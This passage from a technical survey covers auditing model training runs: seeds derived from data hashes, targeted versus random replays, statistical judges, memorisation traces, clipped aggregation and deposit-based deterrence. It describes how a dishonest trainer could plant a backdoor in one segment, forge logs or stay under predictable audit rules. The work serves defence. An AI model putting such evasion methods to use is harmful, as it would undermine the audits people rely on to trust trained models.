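A trainer could also make many small changes, each just within the tolerance. To limit this, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* gives the trainer a budget for differences close to the threshold, and repeated cheating uses up that budget. Cheating in a single step would use little of it, so the tolerance has to be tight enough that even the largest change it allows in one step does no harm.

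### Fixing the data, their order and the seeds

A step can also be computed correctly on data chosen to do harm. Someone who knows the current weights can construct a batch, or reorder existing examples, so that an honest update moves the model in a chosen direction. Replaying the step will not reveal this, because the trainer did use the batch in the record. The trainer must therefore commit to the data and their order before knowing the weights at the step where each example is used.

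Choi and colleagues do this by deriving the random seed from the data. The trainer hashes every example $d_1, \dots, d_a$, joins the hashes together with a number $r$ of its choice, and hashes the result:

$$\text{seed} = H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_a)\,\|\,r\big)$$

The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the examples, and an auditor with the data can recompute the seed. Changing one letter in one example changes the seed, and with it the initial weights and the entire order. A trainer therefore cannot design an example for a particular moment in training, because adding it would change when it appears and what the weights are by then. The method also makes it much harder to hide a backdoor in the initial weights, as in the work of Bogdanov and colleagues, because the trainer can no longer choose these weights directly.

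The number $r$ lets an honest trainer repeat an experiment with a different seed, but it also lets a dishonest one try many seeds and keep the most useful. It has 32 bits, which allows about four billion attempts, far too few to gather a large set of poisoned examples in one batch. In a run of 100,000 batches, the chance that 250 particular examples all fall into the same batch is less than one in $10^{1{,}000}$. But a trainer might manage to place one or two examples where it wants them. Taking $r$ from a public randomness beacon, after the trainer has committed to the data, would remove this choice.

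Putting training data in a random order does not make harmful data safe, because poisoned documents can plant a backdoor even when they are scattered. Xia and colleagues state that their audit does not cover this kind of poisoning, so someone has to inspect the data separately.

Later systems, including OVIG, also fix the order of the batches in advance. Open-1B computes its order from a seed and a list of the data files. Ordinary software may change the order when the number of GPUs changes, but Open-1B's order stays the same, so an auditor with one GPU can rebuild the exact batches that 48 GPUs used.

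The method of Choi and colleagues does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training examples during training and nobody can hash them beforehand. An auditor could instead regenerate the examples from the recorded weights and seeds, if the model's text generation is exactly repeatable. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes recent progress on repeatable generation. An early version gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a model with 8 billion weights, but reduced its speed by about 61.5%. Developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut the slowdown to about 34% and helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. For an audit, the trainer would also have to commit in advance to the tasks and the rule for awarding rewards, since changing either could steer the model without making any update incorrect.

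## Screening the steps that are not replayed

An auditor who replays 10 of 1,000 segments leaves 990 unchecked. Replaying all of them takes a lot of compute, but some measurements take little enough to make on every segment. If one of these measurements made the false segment stand out, the auditor could choose to replay that segment rather than rely on a 1% chance of picking it at random.

### Replaying the largest weight changes

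Jia and colleagues built a rule of this kind into Proof-of-Learning. After each epoch, the auditor measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and replays the $Q$ largest moves. Honest updates tend to be small, because large ones overshoot. Someone who fabricates part of a record often has to connect unrelated weights, which takes a large move.

To test the rule, the researchers joined two separate training runs into one record, with a single false step at the join. That step was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, and far larger than any honest update. In a record of 200 epochs with 390 steps each, an auditor who replays the largest update from every epoch replays 200 steps and is certain to include the join. If the auditor picks 200 steps at random instead, the chance of including it is 1 in 390.

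Choi and colleagues found that the method also catches a less drastic cheat. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and secretly added data to one segment. Adding 50% more text of the same kind made the weights move noticeably further in that segment, and so did adding just 5% of a different kind, taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. Replaying the segment then exposed the cheat. But the researchers warn that their checks would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

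Measuring these distances requires no training, but somebody has to read every checkpoint, which can mean petabytes of data for a large model. The trainer could report the distances instead, but a dishonest trainer could misreport the distance that would expose its dishonest update.

The auditor also has to compare updates from around the same point in training. Updates usually shrink as the learning rate falls, so the largest in a run tend to come early, and a false update near the end may look small beside them. Jia and colleagues therefore rank updates within each epoch, and Choi and colleagues compare each segment with its neighbours.

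A more serious problem is that the trainer has all the checkpoints before committing to them, and so can predict which segments the auditor will replay. If the auditor replays the 10 largest moves and the false one ranks eleventh, the chance of catching it is zero, compared with 1% from random draws. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that someone who knows $Q$ can keep a false update off the list. They suggested replaying more of the largest updates, adding some random ones, or testing the model's performance periodically.

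### The dispute over Proof-of-Learning

After other researchers forged logs that passed Proof-of-Learning's checks, Fang, Jia and colleagues replied in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (2022). They conceded that a forger could exploit the fixed tolerance, the rule for choosing which updates to replay, and access to the training data.

Fang and colleagues objected, however, to how the attackers had tested their method. The differences between honest replays and the record were about ten times smaller than in the original experiments, which suggested that the attackers had created and checked their logs on the same machine. The attackers had also chosen the number of steps between checkpoints, which the auditor is supposed to set. With 10 steps instead of 100, the attack failed on one of the image datasets. Fang and colleagues argued that timestamping the logs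 and publishing only hashes of the data would greatly reduce the problem.

This reply was too optimistic. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that the existing checks were not robust, and that designing a provably robust version would require a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

The forgers in this dispute had not trained the model themselves, but a trainer under audit can exploit a predictable selection rule too.

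### Mixing targeted and random draws

An auditor can use a predictable rule safely by adding random draws to it. In the protocol of Choi and colleagues, the auditor runs several checks that take little compute on every segment, replays any that look suspicious, and then replays a random sample from the whole run. The auditor also needs the random draws to catch a trainer who cheats in every segment, because then no segment looks unusual compared with the others.

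Suppose that one of $K$ segments is bad. The cheap checks select $t$ segments, and the bad one is among them with probability $a$. The auditor replays those $t$ segments and draws $r$ more at random from the rest. The chance of catching the cheat is

$$P_{\text{catch}} = a + (1-a)\,\frac{r}{K-t}$$

For a run of 1,000 segments, this gives the first three rows of the table. The last row uses the exact formula for random draws.

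| Cheat | 10 random | 5 targeted, 5 random | 10 targeted, 10 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bad segment, always selected by the checks | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 bad segment, selected half the time | 1% | 50% | 51% |
| 1 bad segment, never selected | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 200 bad segments, none selected | 89% | 68% | 90% |

Replacing half of the random draws with targeted ones does little harm when only one segment is bad, because random draws would rarely find it anyway. It does much more harm when the cheating is spread over many segments and the lightweight checks miss it. Keeping all 10 random draws and adding the targeted replays to them is therefore better, even though this doubles the number of replays in the example.

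Only the random draws need to be unpredictable. If the trainer knows the low-compute checks and can avoid them, $a$ is zero, and the auditor can guarantee only the chance of detection that the random draws provide.

### Statistics from every step

Before replaying any segments, SciCheck screens the run with what Nguyen and colleagues call a statistical judge. For every step, the scientist reports 15 or 16 numbers, such as the loss (the model's error on the batch), the size of the gradient and the distance the weights moved. The auditor trains a reference model with the same settings, then trains a second network to recognise what these numbers normally look like. The judge rejects a run if more than 30% of its steps look unusual.

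It also rejects a run if a quantity called the effective signal is too low. This measures how far the entries of the gradient agree in sign. If $\bar g$ is their mean and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, then

$$\eta = \frac{\bar g^2}{\bar g^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here $\eta$ is the effective signal, not the learning rate. The denominator is the average of the squared entries. For a gradient with entries 3, 2, 2 and 1, the mean is 2 and the average square is 4.5, so $\eta = 2^2/4.5 \approx 0.89$. If a cheater changes one of the 2s to −2, the average square stays the same but the mean falls to 1, and $\eta$ falls to about 0.22.

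If a cheater flips each entry's sign with probability $s$, the mean shrinks to about $1-2s$ times its honest value, and the effective signal falls to $(1-2s)^2$ times its honest value. Flipping 10% of the signs leaves 64% of the signal, flipping 30% leaves 16%, and flipping half leaves almost nothing.

The judge rejected runs whose average signal was below 40% of the auditor's. As the formula predicts, it caught every run in which the scientist had flipped 30% or 50% of the signs. When the scientist flipped 10%, the judge caught 29% of the runs with the convolutional network and none of the other runs.

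The statistics were almost useless for detecting fabricated runs, because the forger had filled the gaps with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics. When the researchers compared a random fabricated run with a random honest one, each of the three anomaly detectors they tried rated the fabricated run as more unusual at most 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

A more basic weakness of the judge is that the scientist reports the statistics, so a scientist who submits statistics from a separate honest run will pass. Nguyen and colleagues suggest recomputing the statistics whenever the auditor replays a segment and comparing them with the reported ones. This would expose a scientist whose reports are false throughout a run, but if the report for only one segment is false, the auditor still has to draw that segment to catch it.

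Screening is also slow, because the auditor has to train the reference model. Verifying one run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training it. For a single run, replaying every segment would be faster and much more conclusive. The judge makes more sense if the auditor can use one reference model to screen many runs.

Even with truthful statistics, the judge could not detect a lone false step, because it averages the effective signal over the whole run, and one unusual step in 100,000 is far below 30%. The auditor could instead use the scores of individual steps to decide which segments to replay, but 2–4% of the steps in honest runs already looked unusual. If 2% of the steps in a long run look unusual and they are scattered at random, about 87% of the 100-step segments will contain at least one. The auditor would have to pick out the most extreme scores, and the false step might not be among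 them.

### Measurements that the trainer does not report

A trusted party can sometimes collect the statistics instead. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) studies training split among many untrusted computers, each of which handles a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. Trusted "verifier nodes" between these computers compare every message with a running average of earlier ones, using several measures of distance, and flag those that differ too much. This requires little computation, and the nodes can run on ordinary processors.

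The researchers tested the method with up to 176 computers and models of up to 4 billion weights. It consistently scored above 0.9 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of cheaters caught with the share of accusations that are correct. The researchers argue that random checks alone are not enough here, because some attacks can damage training within a few steps.

Across more than 75 attack set-ups, the method usually caught the attacks that did the most damage to the model's performance, but could miss weaker ones. Missing weaker attacks may be acceptable when the aim is to keep training on course, but it is a problem for detecting backdoors, because whoever plants one wants the model's ordinary performance to stay the same.

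SENTINEL also tolerates isolated deviations, to avoid banning honest participants. It bans a computer immediately only if a message exceeds the limit by a factor of about 100. For smaller deviations, it counts violations and bans the computer after five. Every 100 clean steps in a row take one violation off the count. A participant who deviates moderately in a single step therefore stays in the run.

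If a trainer owns all the hardware, an auditor would need trusted measuring devices inside the trainer's data centre. These devices would also have to detect a false update the first time it appeared.

### Traces of recently seen data

Choi and colleagues proposed a test that uses the checkpoints themselves and does not rely on reported statistics. Language models briefly do better on text they have just seen in training. To measure this for a piece of data $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the auditor compares the loss on $d$ with the average loss on validation data, which the trainer has kept out of training:

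$$M(d, W) = \bar L_{\text{val}}(W) - L(d, W)$$

The auditor then calculates how much this changes over segment $i$:

$$\Delta(d, i) = M(d, W_i) - M(d, W_{i-1})$$

Suppose the average loss on validation data is 3.0 both before and after the segment, while the loss on one passage from the segment falls from 3.0 to 2.8. Then $M$ rises from 0 to 0.2, so $\Delta = 0.2$. If the trainer used the declared data, these increases should be largest, on average, at the checkpoint immediately after the segment.

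The test takes little computation because the auditor samples only 1% of the data in each segment and only runs the model, which takes about a third as much computation as training on the same data. The whole procedure calculates four losses for each sampled item: two on the segment's own data, one on validation data and one on data from elsewhere in the run. It therefore takes about $4 \times 1\% \times \tfrac13 \approx 1.3\%$ of the computation used for the original training.

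In experiments with GPT-2, the test detected checkpoints that the researchers had made up without training, because these contained no trace of the data they had supposedly been trained on. It also detected where two runs had been joined, because the model's memory of earlier segments stopped abruptly at the join.

The test can also estimate how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. The auditor first finds the value of $\Delta$ that 10% of the validation data falls below. About 10% of any skipped items should also fall below that value, because the model has not seen them either. Items the trainer used should fall below it less often. If 2% of the sampled items fall below it, the trainer skipped at most about $2\%/10\% = 20\%$ of the segment's data. The researchers tried skipping 5%, 50% and 95% of the data, and could distinguish even the 5% case from honest training.

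The test has no comparable way to find secretly added data, because the auditor does not know what to look for. A model can memorize all the declared data and still have trained on other data. In the researchers' own experiments, the test showed no difference when they added data to a segment, and only the larger weight change revealed the addition. The 2026 tests by Liu and Sharma confirmed this weakness.

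The same weakness makes the test unsuitable for detecting cheating concentrated in a single step. A trainer who uses every declared batch and then alters the weights in one step may leave all the expected traces. Even if the false step replaces an honest one, only one batch in a segment of 100 steps is missing. That is 1% of the data, and the smallest omission tested was 5%. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small changes to the weights. They also found that the traces grow stronger in larger models but seem weaker near the end of training, when a planted change is most likely to survive.

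### Limiting what one participant can do

An auditor can also limit how much harm a single false step can do, so that a cheater needs many of them. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) combines such a limit with random checks, for groups of volunteers who train a model together over the internet. In each step, every participant computes a gradient from a different part of the batch, and the group combines the gradients. If it simply averages them, one dishonest participant can change the result by any amount.

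The researchers replaced the average with a method called CenteredClip, which limits how strongly each participant can pull on the result. Given gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and a limit $\tau$, it finds the value $x$ for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (g_i - x)\,\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i - x\rVert}\right\} = 0$$

Suppose the gradients are single numbers. Fifteen participants send 1, one sends 1,000, and $\tau = 1$. The ordinary average is about 63. With the limit, the extreme value's difference from the result $x$ counts as only 1, so $15(1-x) + 1 = 0$ and $x \approx 1.07$.

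A cheater could still do harm by making small changes over many steps, so the group also checks gradients at random. Participants publish hashes of their gradients, and after each step a shared random draw picks some of them to recompute the gradients of others. If someone reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation, and the group bans either the cheater or the false accuser. Gorbunov and colleagues prove that this limits both the harm a cheater can do in one step and the expected number of steps in which it can cheat.

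In a test of the system on an image classifier with 16 participants, seven began cheating at the same time. The group usually banned all seven within about 150 steps. With strong clipping and two checkers per step, the model recovered its accuracy after every type of attack tested. The checkers used an eighth of the computing power.

A participant who cheats in only one step would probably escape. With two checks per step among 16 participants, the chance of being checked in that step is roughly one in eight, and some checkers may also be dishonest. Clipping limits the effect of that one step. However, the guarantee covers only whether training still reaches a good solution, and a model that performs well can contain a backdoor.

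*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used a related approach on a much larger scale. Anyone with enough computing power could help train the language model, which has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants trained separately for 30 steps at a time and then shared their changes to the weights. The system scaled each contribution relative to the median size, so nobody could dominate by sending a very large one.

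A validator also ran quick checks on every participant, such as whether their copy of the model was up to date. For some participants, it measured whether their contribution reduced the model's loss on small samples of data. Participants lost points if their contribution helped more with random data than with the data assigned to them, which suggested that they had not done their own share of the work. These checks measure whether a contribution is useful and do not replay the training that produced it, so a contribution that improves the model and also plants a hidden behaviour might pass.

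### A limit for a single trainer

CenteredClip needs an honest majority to compare each participant with. A trainer who controls the whole run has no such peers, so the auditor needs a limit that works without them. The training rule could fix in advance how far the weights may move in one segment. The auditor would then measure the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and reject any record in which a distance exceeds the limit.

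Suppose an honest segment moves the weights by 1 unit, and the limit is 1.5 units. A false result can then differ from the honest one by at most 2.5 units, when the two move the weights in opposite directions. To shift the weights by 25 units, a trainer needs at least 10 false segments (ignoring how the honest segments in between respond to the change). With an audit rate of 1%, this raises the chance of catching the cheat from 1% for a single false segment to 9.6% for 10.

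The limit has to apply to whole segments. If it applied only to single steps, the trainer might spread the change over 10 consecutive steps within one segment, and the auditor would still have only a 1% chance of drawing that segment.

A limit could also become stricter as the learning rate falls. Covenant-72B's planned schedule lowered participants' learning rate from $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ during the main phase of training. If honest segments in the example also move the weights a tenth as far near the end, the limit can fall from 1.5 units to 0.15. A false segment can then shift the weights by at most 0.25 units. The same change would take 100 segments, so a trainer could no longer fit it into the last few, and the chance of catching it would rise to 65%.

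The benefit depends on how large a change the cheat requires. A backdoor that needs a shift of only 2 units fits within one early segment, and the chance of catching it stays at 1%. Choi and colleagues warn that small changes to the weights may be enough for a backdoor, and nobody has established a minimum size. A very strict limit could also interfere with honest training. In Gorbunov and colleagues' image-classification tests, strong clipping lowered final accuracy by only 0.6% when nobody was cheating, but an auditor who wants to rule out small backdoors might need a much tighter limit.

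## Setting the penalty against the gain from cheating

An auditor who replays 1% of a run will usually miss a backdoor planted in one segment. A large penalty can partly make up for this, because it may deter someone from taking even a 1% risk of being caught.

The economist Gary Becker developed this reasoning in 1968, in *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that offenders weigh their expected gain against their expected loss, so a larger fine can make up for a smaller chance of conviction. Game theorists study a similar problem as an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides how often to check.

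### The deterrence condition

Suppose a client pays $P$ for a run that passes its audit. If the auditor rejects the run, the client keeps the payment and the trainer also pays a penalty $L$, usually out of a deposit. Honest training costs $C$, and the auditor wrongly rejects an honest run with probability $f$. On average, an honest trainer earns

$$(1-f)P - fL - C$$

A trainer who cheats saves an amount $S$ of the training cost. If the auditor accepts the run, the trainer also makes a private gain $V$, such as the value of a backdoor to whoever planted it. If the auditor rejects the run with probability $c$, the trainer earns on average

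$$(1-c)(P+V) - cL - (C-S)$$

Subtracting the second expression from the first shows that honesty pays better when

$$(c-f)(P+L) > S + (1-c)V$$

The left side is the extra chance of rejection from cheating, multiplied by everything the trainer loses in a rejection. The right side is the cost saved, plus the private gain multiplied by the chance of acceptance.

Su and colleagues use this condition to set deposits in OVIG. The client places the payment in escrow before training begins, and the provider posts a deposit. If any replayed segment fails, the provider loses the payment and some or all of the deposit. The penalty must at least cover the auditing committee's fee.

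### A backdoor worth $1 million

Suppose the trainer plants a backdoor in one of the run's 1,000 segments. This saves no training cost, but the backdoor is worth $1 million to the trainer if the model passes the audit. The auditor replays 10 segments and wrongly rejects 0.5% of honest runs.

Out of 10,000 honest runs, the auditor rejects 50. Out of 10,000 runs with one bad segment, the auditor draws that segment in 100 and rejects those runs. In the other 9,900, all the replayed segments are honest, but rounding still causes about 49.5 false rejections. In total, the auditor rejects about 149.5 of the tampered runs, 99.5 more than of the honest ones. Tampering therefore raises the chance of rejection by 0.995 percentage points, almost the same as the 1% audit rate.

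In symbols, if the audit rate is $a$, then $c = a + (1-a)f$. The extra chance of rejection is $a(1-f)$, and the chance of acceptance is $(1-a)(1-f)$. The factor $(1-f)$ appears on both sides of the condition and cancels, which leaves

$$P + L > \frac{1-a}{a}\,V$$

The required sum falls quickly as the audit rate rises:

| Audit rate | Payment plus penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $99 million |
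| 5% | $19 million |
| 10% | $9 million |
| 50% | $1 million |
| 95% | $53,000 |

Xia and colleagues reach the same ratio for a 200-step run from which the auditor draws ten steps. The loss must be more than 19 times the gain if one step is false, 3.4 times if five are false and 1.45 times if ten are. Their calculation assumes that somebody can enforce the penalty and that the trainer cares only about average profit. They did not test it with real deposits.

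It is easy to get the effect of false rejections wrong. Su and colleagues define the chance in their formula as the probability that the audit detects the cheat. Someone who takes that to mean only true detections would enter 1% for a single bad segment, subtract the false rejection rate of 0.5%, and get

$$\frac{0.99 \times \$1\text{ million}}{0.01 - 0.005} = \$198\text{ million}$$

This is twice the correct figure, because a cheating trainer can also fail through rounding. An audit rate of 0.4% would require a deposit of about $249 million, whereas the same reading implies that no deposit would be large enough if the audit rate were below the false rejection rate. The formula gives the right answer if the chance includes every reason for rejecting a cheating run.

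The deposits that Su and colleagues list do not seem to contain this mistake. For segments of 2,000 steps, the deposit is $2,436 at an audit rate of 1%, $493 at 5%, and $256 at 10%. Subtracting the committee's costs from each deposit leaves about $24.34 divided by the audit rate, with no deduction for false rejections.

The sums are so small because they only have to deter cheating that would gain a provider about $24, on a fine-tuning job that fits on a single consumer graphics card. A deposit of $493 may be enough to stop the provider from skipping work there. At the same audit rate, deterring someone who expects to make $1 million from a backdoor would require a $19 million deposit.

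### Why skipping work is easier to deter

Suppose a training run costs $1 million, and the trainer skips 10% of it to save $100,000. Ten replays catch this 65% of the time, so cheating loses money on average if the withheld payment plus the penalty exceeds about $154,000. The payment alone is normally much larger than that. If the client has already paid and cannot get the money back, a deposit of $154,000 is enough.

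The table compares this with other cheats, again with 10 replays and a false rejection rate of 0.5%:

| Cheat | Gain | Extra chance of rejection | Payment plus penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip 0.1% of the run | $1,000 | 1% | $101,000 |
| Skip 1% | $10,000 | 9.6% | $105,000 |
| Skip 10% | $100,000 | 65% | $154,000 |
| Skip everything | $1 million | 99.5% | $1.005 million |
| Plant a backdoor in one segment | $1 million | 1% | $99 million |

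The chance of rejection rises with the amount a trainer saves by skipping work, but not with the value of a backdoor.

### Making honesty the most profitable choice

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a verification scheme designed to make skipping work unprofitable. The aim was to replace the puzzles that Bitcoin miners solve with useful model training, which means paying strangers to train. Earlier attempts to detect every forged training record had failed, so the scheme aims for a weaker property called incentive security, which holds if a trainer earns the most by computing every segment honestly.

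The system sets the random seeds, and verification otherwise works through the usual commitments and random replays.

The argument is simplest if the verifier replays one segment and there is no penalty beyond the lost payment. Suppose the trainer computes a share $h$ of the segments honestly and skips the rest at no cost. The run passes with probability $h$, so the average profit is

$$hP - hC = h(P-C)$$

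If the payment exceeds the training cost, the trainer's expected profit is largest when it trains every segment honestly ($h = 1$). In the run of 1,000 segments, skipping one saves 0.1% of the cost but adds a 0.1% risk of losing the whole payment, so the expected loss is larger than the saving. The result does not depend on the length of the run. A single replay makes skipping unprofitable even in a run of a million segments, although it would almost never catch a trainer who skipped just one.

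But a trainer who skips work also finishes sooner and can start another job. Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *SEDULity*, a later scheme of the same kind, therefore compare profit per unit of time. The training time is proportional to $h$, so with one replay and no penalty the profit rate is

$$\frac{h(P-C)}{h} = P - C$$

whatever share the trainer skips. A trainer who skips half of every job gets paid half as often but completes twice as many jobs. Honesty no longer has an advantage, though a second replay or any penalty restores it.

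Speed matters even more if several trainers race to finish the same job and only the winner gets paid. Zhao and colleagues prove that their scheme can still make honesty the best choice. Without a penalty, the number of replays only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of segments. For example, if the payment is twice the training cost and the race is not too fierce, 16 replays are enough for 1,000 segments and 30 for a million. If a caught trainer also pays a penalty about as large as the payment, the number of replays does not have to grow.

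The proof assumes that an honest trainer wins often enough to make a profit. Cao and colleagues object that if everyone is honest, the trainer with the most computing power should always win, so the others have a reason to cheat. This is a good argument for assigning each job to one trainer.

Zhao and colleagues tested the scheme on two small image-recognition tasks, each divided into 1,000 segments, with no race and no penalty. The payment was twice the computing cost. Honest training was the most profitable strategy even when each verifier replayed only one segment. With ten or more replays per verifier, a cheating trainer lost money unless it trained at least 90% of the segments honestly.

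### When a majority vote makes cheating pay

Adding verifiers can weaken the scheme if each draws a separate sample and the majority decides. Zhao and colleagues consider a trainer who skips one of 1,000 segments while five verifiers each replay 50. Each verifier has a 5% chance of drawing the skipped segment and, if it does, only a 50% chance of recognising it, because the trainer can pass it off as one of the harmless variations the scheme uses to keep verifiers attentive. Each verifier therefore has a 2.5% chance of catching the cheat.

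A single verifier would reject the run 2.5% of the time. A majority of the five verifiers would reject it only about 0.015% of the time, because at least three would have to find the same bad segment. Cheating saves the trainer 0.1% of the training cost, so it is profitable.

If one vote were enough to reject a run, the chance of rejection would rise to about 12%, but a single dishonest verifier could block every honest trainer. The researchers instead tie the payment to the votes, so a trainer approved by four of five verifiers gets four fifths of the money. OVIG avoids the problem by having all its committee members replay the same segments, so a bad segment that is drawn should fail with every honest member. The majority vote then protects against dishonest members without making cheating harder to catch.

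### Choosing the audit rate

A client can deter cheating with a low audit rate and a very large deposit, but the deposit costs money even if the trainer never loses it. An honest trainer has to tie up the capital and accept the risk of losing it to a false rejection, and will charge the client for both. A higher audit rate allows a smaller deposit but means paying for more replays, so the cheapest combination depends on the cost of replays, the cost of capital, and the risk of false rejection.

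Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, put the cost of tied-up capital at 0.013% to 0.020% per day, based on low-risk returns available elsewhere. At 0.015% per day, tying up a deposit for a 100-day run costs 1.5% of its value. A $99 million deposit would therefore cost almost $1.5 million, more than the backdoor is worth.

The next table uses this rate for a $1 million training run. It assumes that replaying a segment costs as much as training it, that 0.05% of honest segments fail, and that the backdoor is worth $1 million. The trainer also has to wait for the withheld payment, so the table treats it as part of the deposit. All amounts are in thousands of dollars.

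| Audit rate | Payment plus penalty | Replay cost | Cost of capital | Average loss from false rejection | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,000 | 10 | 1,485 | 494 | 1,989 |
| 5% | 19,000 | 50 | 285 | 469 | 804 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 100 | 135 | 439 | 674 |
| 20% | 4,000 | 200 | 60 | 381 | 641 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 15 | 221 | 736 |

The cheapest audit rate is a little under 20%, far above the 1% that seems cheapest if one counts only the cost of replays. The loss from false rejections changes slowly with the audit rate, because auditing more often means rejecting more honest runs but taking a smaller penalty from each. Few trainers would accept a 20% rate, though, because the auditor would reject almost one honest run in ten and take $4 million each time.

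If both sides use identical arithmetic, honest runs never fail and that column disappears. Write $k$ for the cost of capital over the whole run, here 1.5%. The total cost is then

$$aC + kV\,\frac{1-a}{a}$$

and it is smallest when

$$a = \sqrt{\frac{kV}{C}}$$

With the figures above, the best audit rate is about 12%, and the total cost is about $230,000. That total leaves out the cost of slower training, which can be large if the two sides use different kinds of chips.

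If $kV$ is greater than $C$, the formula puts the best checking rate above 100%, so replaying the entire run is cheaper than any combination of sampling and deposits. With capital costs of 1.5%, this happens when the private gain is more than about 67 times the cost of training. The gain could be that large for a $1 million fine-tuning job on a model that a bank or a government will use.

Su and colleagues recommend an audit rate of 5% or 10% for their small fine-tuning job. They also show that the cost of the audit can raise the required deposit. When they cut the segments to one step, the deposit fell to $714 at an audit rate of 10% but rose to $868 at 15%, because the penalty has to cover the costs of a committee that now spends much more time loading checkpoints.

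### Trainers whom a penalty does not deter

**The trainer cannot pay.** A penalty deters only up to the amount that somebody can collect. Zhao and colleagues note that an infinite penalty would solve the problem of cheating, but would also require an infinite deposit. If the most a trainer can lose is $P+L$, the deterrence condition gives the lowest audit rate that still works:

$$a > \frac{V}{V+P+L}$$

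Suppose a provider can put at most $20 million at stake. Deterring a backdoor worth $1 million then requires an audit rate of about 5%, but deterring one worth $100 million requires about 83%.

The person who tampers with the run may also not be the one who pays the penalty. Zhao and colleagues mention an attack on model training at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which sought $1.1 million in damages from an intern. A deposit gives a company a reason to watch its staff, but an employee who has taken a bribe may not care whether the company loses the deposit.

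**The trainer values sabotage more than any fine.** An intelligence service might willingly forfeit $99 million to place a backdoor in a rival's military software. The required deposit also rises in proportion to the backdoor's value, which the auditor has to guess. If the true gain is ten times the guess, the deposit is only a tenth of what is needed to deter cheating. The gain from skipping work is much easier to estimate, because it can't exceed the cost of the run.

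**The trainer expects to be gone before anyone finds out.** A client who returns the deposit after a successful audit has nothing left to take if the backdoor comes to light two years later. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation may still deter an established company, but not one that its owners plan to close. The timing of the audit matters too. The deterrence condition assumes that the trainer gains nothing from a rejected run. If the client starts using the model before the audit ends, the trainer may make the private gain anyway, so payment plus penalty must exceed

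$$\frac{V}{a(1-f)}$$

At an audit rate of 1%, this raises the required sum only slightly, from $99 million to about $101 million. At 95%, with no false rejections, it raises the sum from $53,000 to $1.05 million. An auditor who relies on a high audit rate should therefore finish before anyone uses the model.

A penalty deters less if a trainer who is caught can keep working with a smaller deposit. Shang and colleagues studied services that run finished models for customers, where a provider can save money on every query by secretly using a cheaper model. Many of these services take only part of the deposit when they catch a provider. If each offence costs 20% of what remains, a $100 deposit falls to $80 and then to $64. The expected penalty shrinks with it, while the saving from cheating stays the same.

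A deposit that is just large enough at the start is therefore too small after the first offence. Shang and colleagues calculate how much larger it must be for a service that checks 1% of queries and takes 20% of the deposit each time it catches cheating. If a provider has a 95% chance of continuing from one day to the next, the deposit must be only about 4% larger. If the chance is 99.9%, it must be about three times as large, because the provider has much longer to profit from a reduced deposit. All three services they examined met the usual one-time condition, but a provider could still have earned more by cheating, up to 8% more in one case.

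The same could happen with a trainer who does many jobs under one deposit. Taking the whole deposit after the first offence solves this, and making the trainer restore the full amount before the next job should too.

When the trainer is a state that breaks an agreement, no client withholds payment and no court can collect a fine. The state faces only political consequences, such as sanctions or the collapse of the agreement, and nobody can set these in advance at 99 times the gain from cheating. Shih and colleagues write that verification between countries is meant to give each country more confidence that the others are keeping their commitments.

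Spot checks give little confidence about a single segment. With an audit rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 0.5%, an honest run passes 99.5% of the time, and a run with one bad segment passes 98.5% of the time. A failed audit is only about three times as likely for the tampered run as for the honest one, so the accused state could blame rounding, at least until both sides had examined the failed segment more closely.

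### Deterrence and harm

The deterrence condition does not include the harm that cheating does to the client or anyone else. A backdoor might earn its maker $1 million and cause $1 billion of damage. In principle, an audit rate of 1% with $99 million at stake deters a trainer who cares only about money. But if a trainer plants the backdoor anyway, the model will pass about 99% of the time.

Suppose that one trainer in 1,000 is beyond deterrence, for any of the reasons above. At an audit rate of 1%, the average harm is about

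$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 0.99 \times \$1\text{ billion} = \$990{,}000$$

per run, however large the deposit. At an audit rate of 95%, it falls to $50,000. Against such trainers only the audit rate helps, so a client who fears a catastrophe should choose it according to the possible harm and not just the trainer's likely gain.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme gives up protection against malicious trainers who cheat in only a few segments. They prove that if a trainer cheats in more than

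$$\frac{2K}{q}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

of $K$ segments and a verifier replays $q$ of them, the run passes with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. For 1,000 segments, 50 replays and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, this comes to about 120 bad segments. A trainer who tampers with only one can escape that verifier 97.5% of the time.

The researchers argue that this is good enough if a few bad segments cannot damage the model much. To make that more likely, they suggest publishing a compressed version of each checkpoint so that verifiers can look for unusually large updates and replay those segments first. They leave the details to future work. A small enough backdoor would still escape this check.

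## Checking every step by full replay or proof

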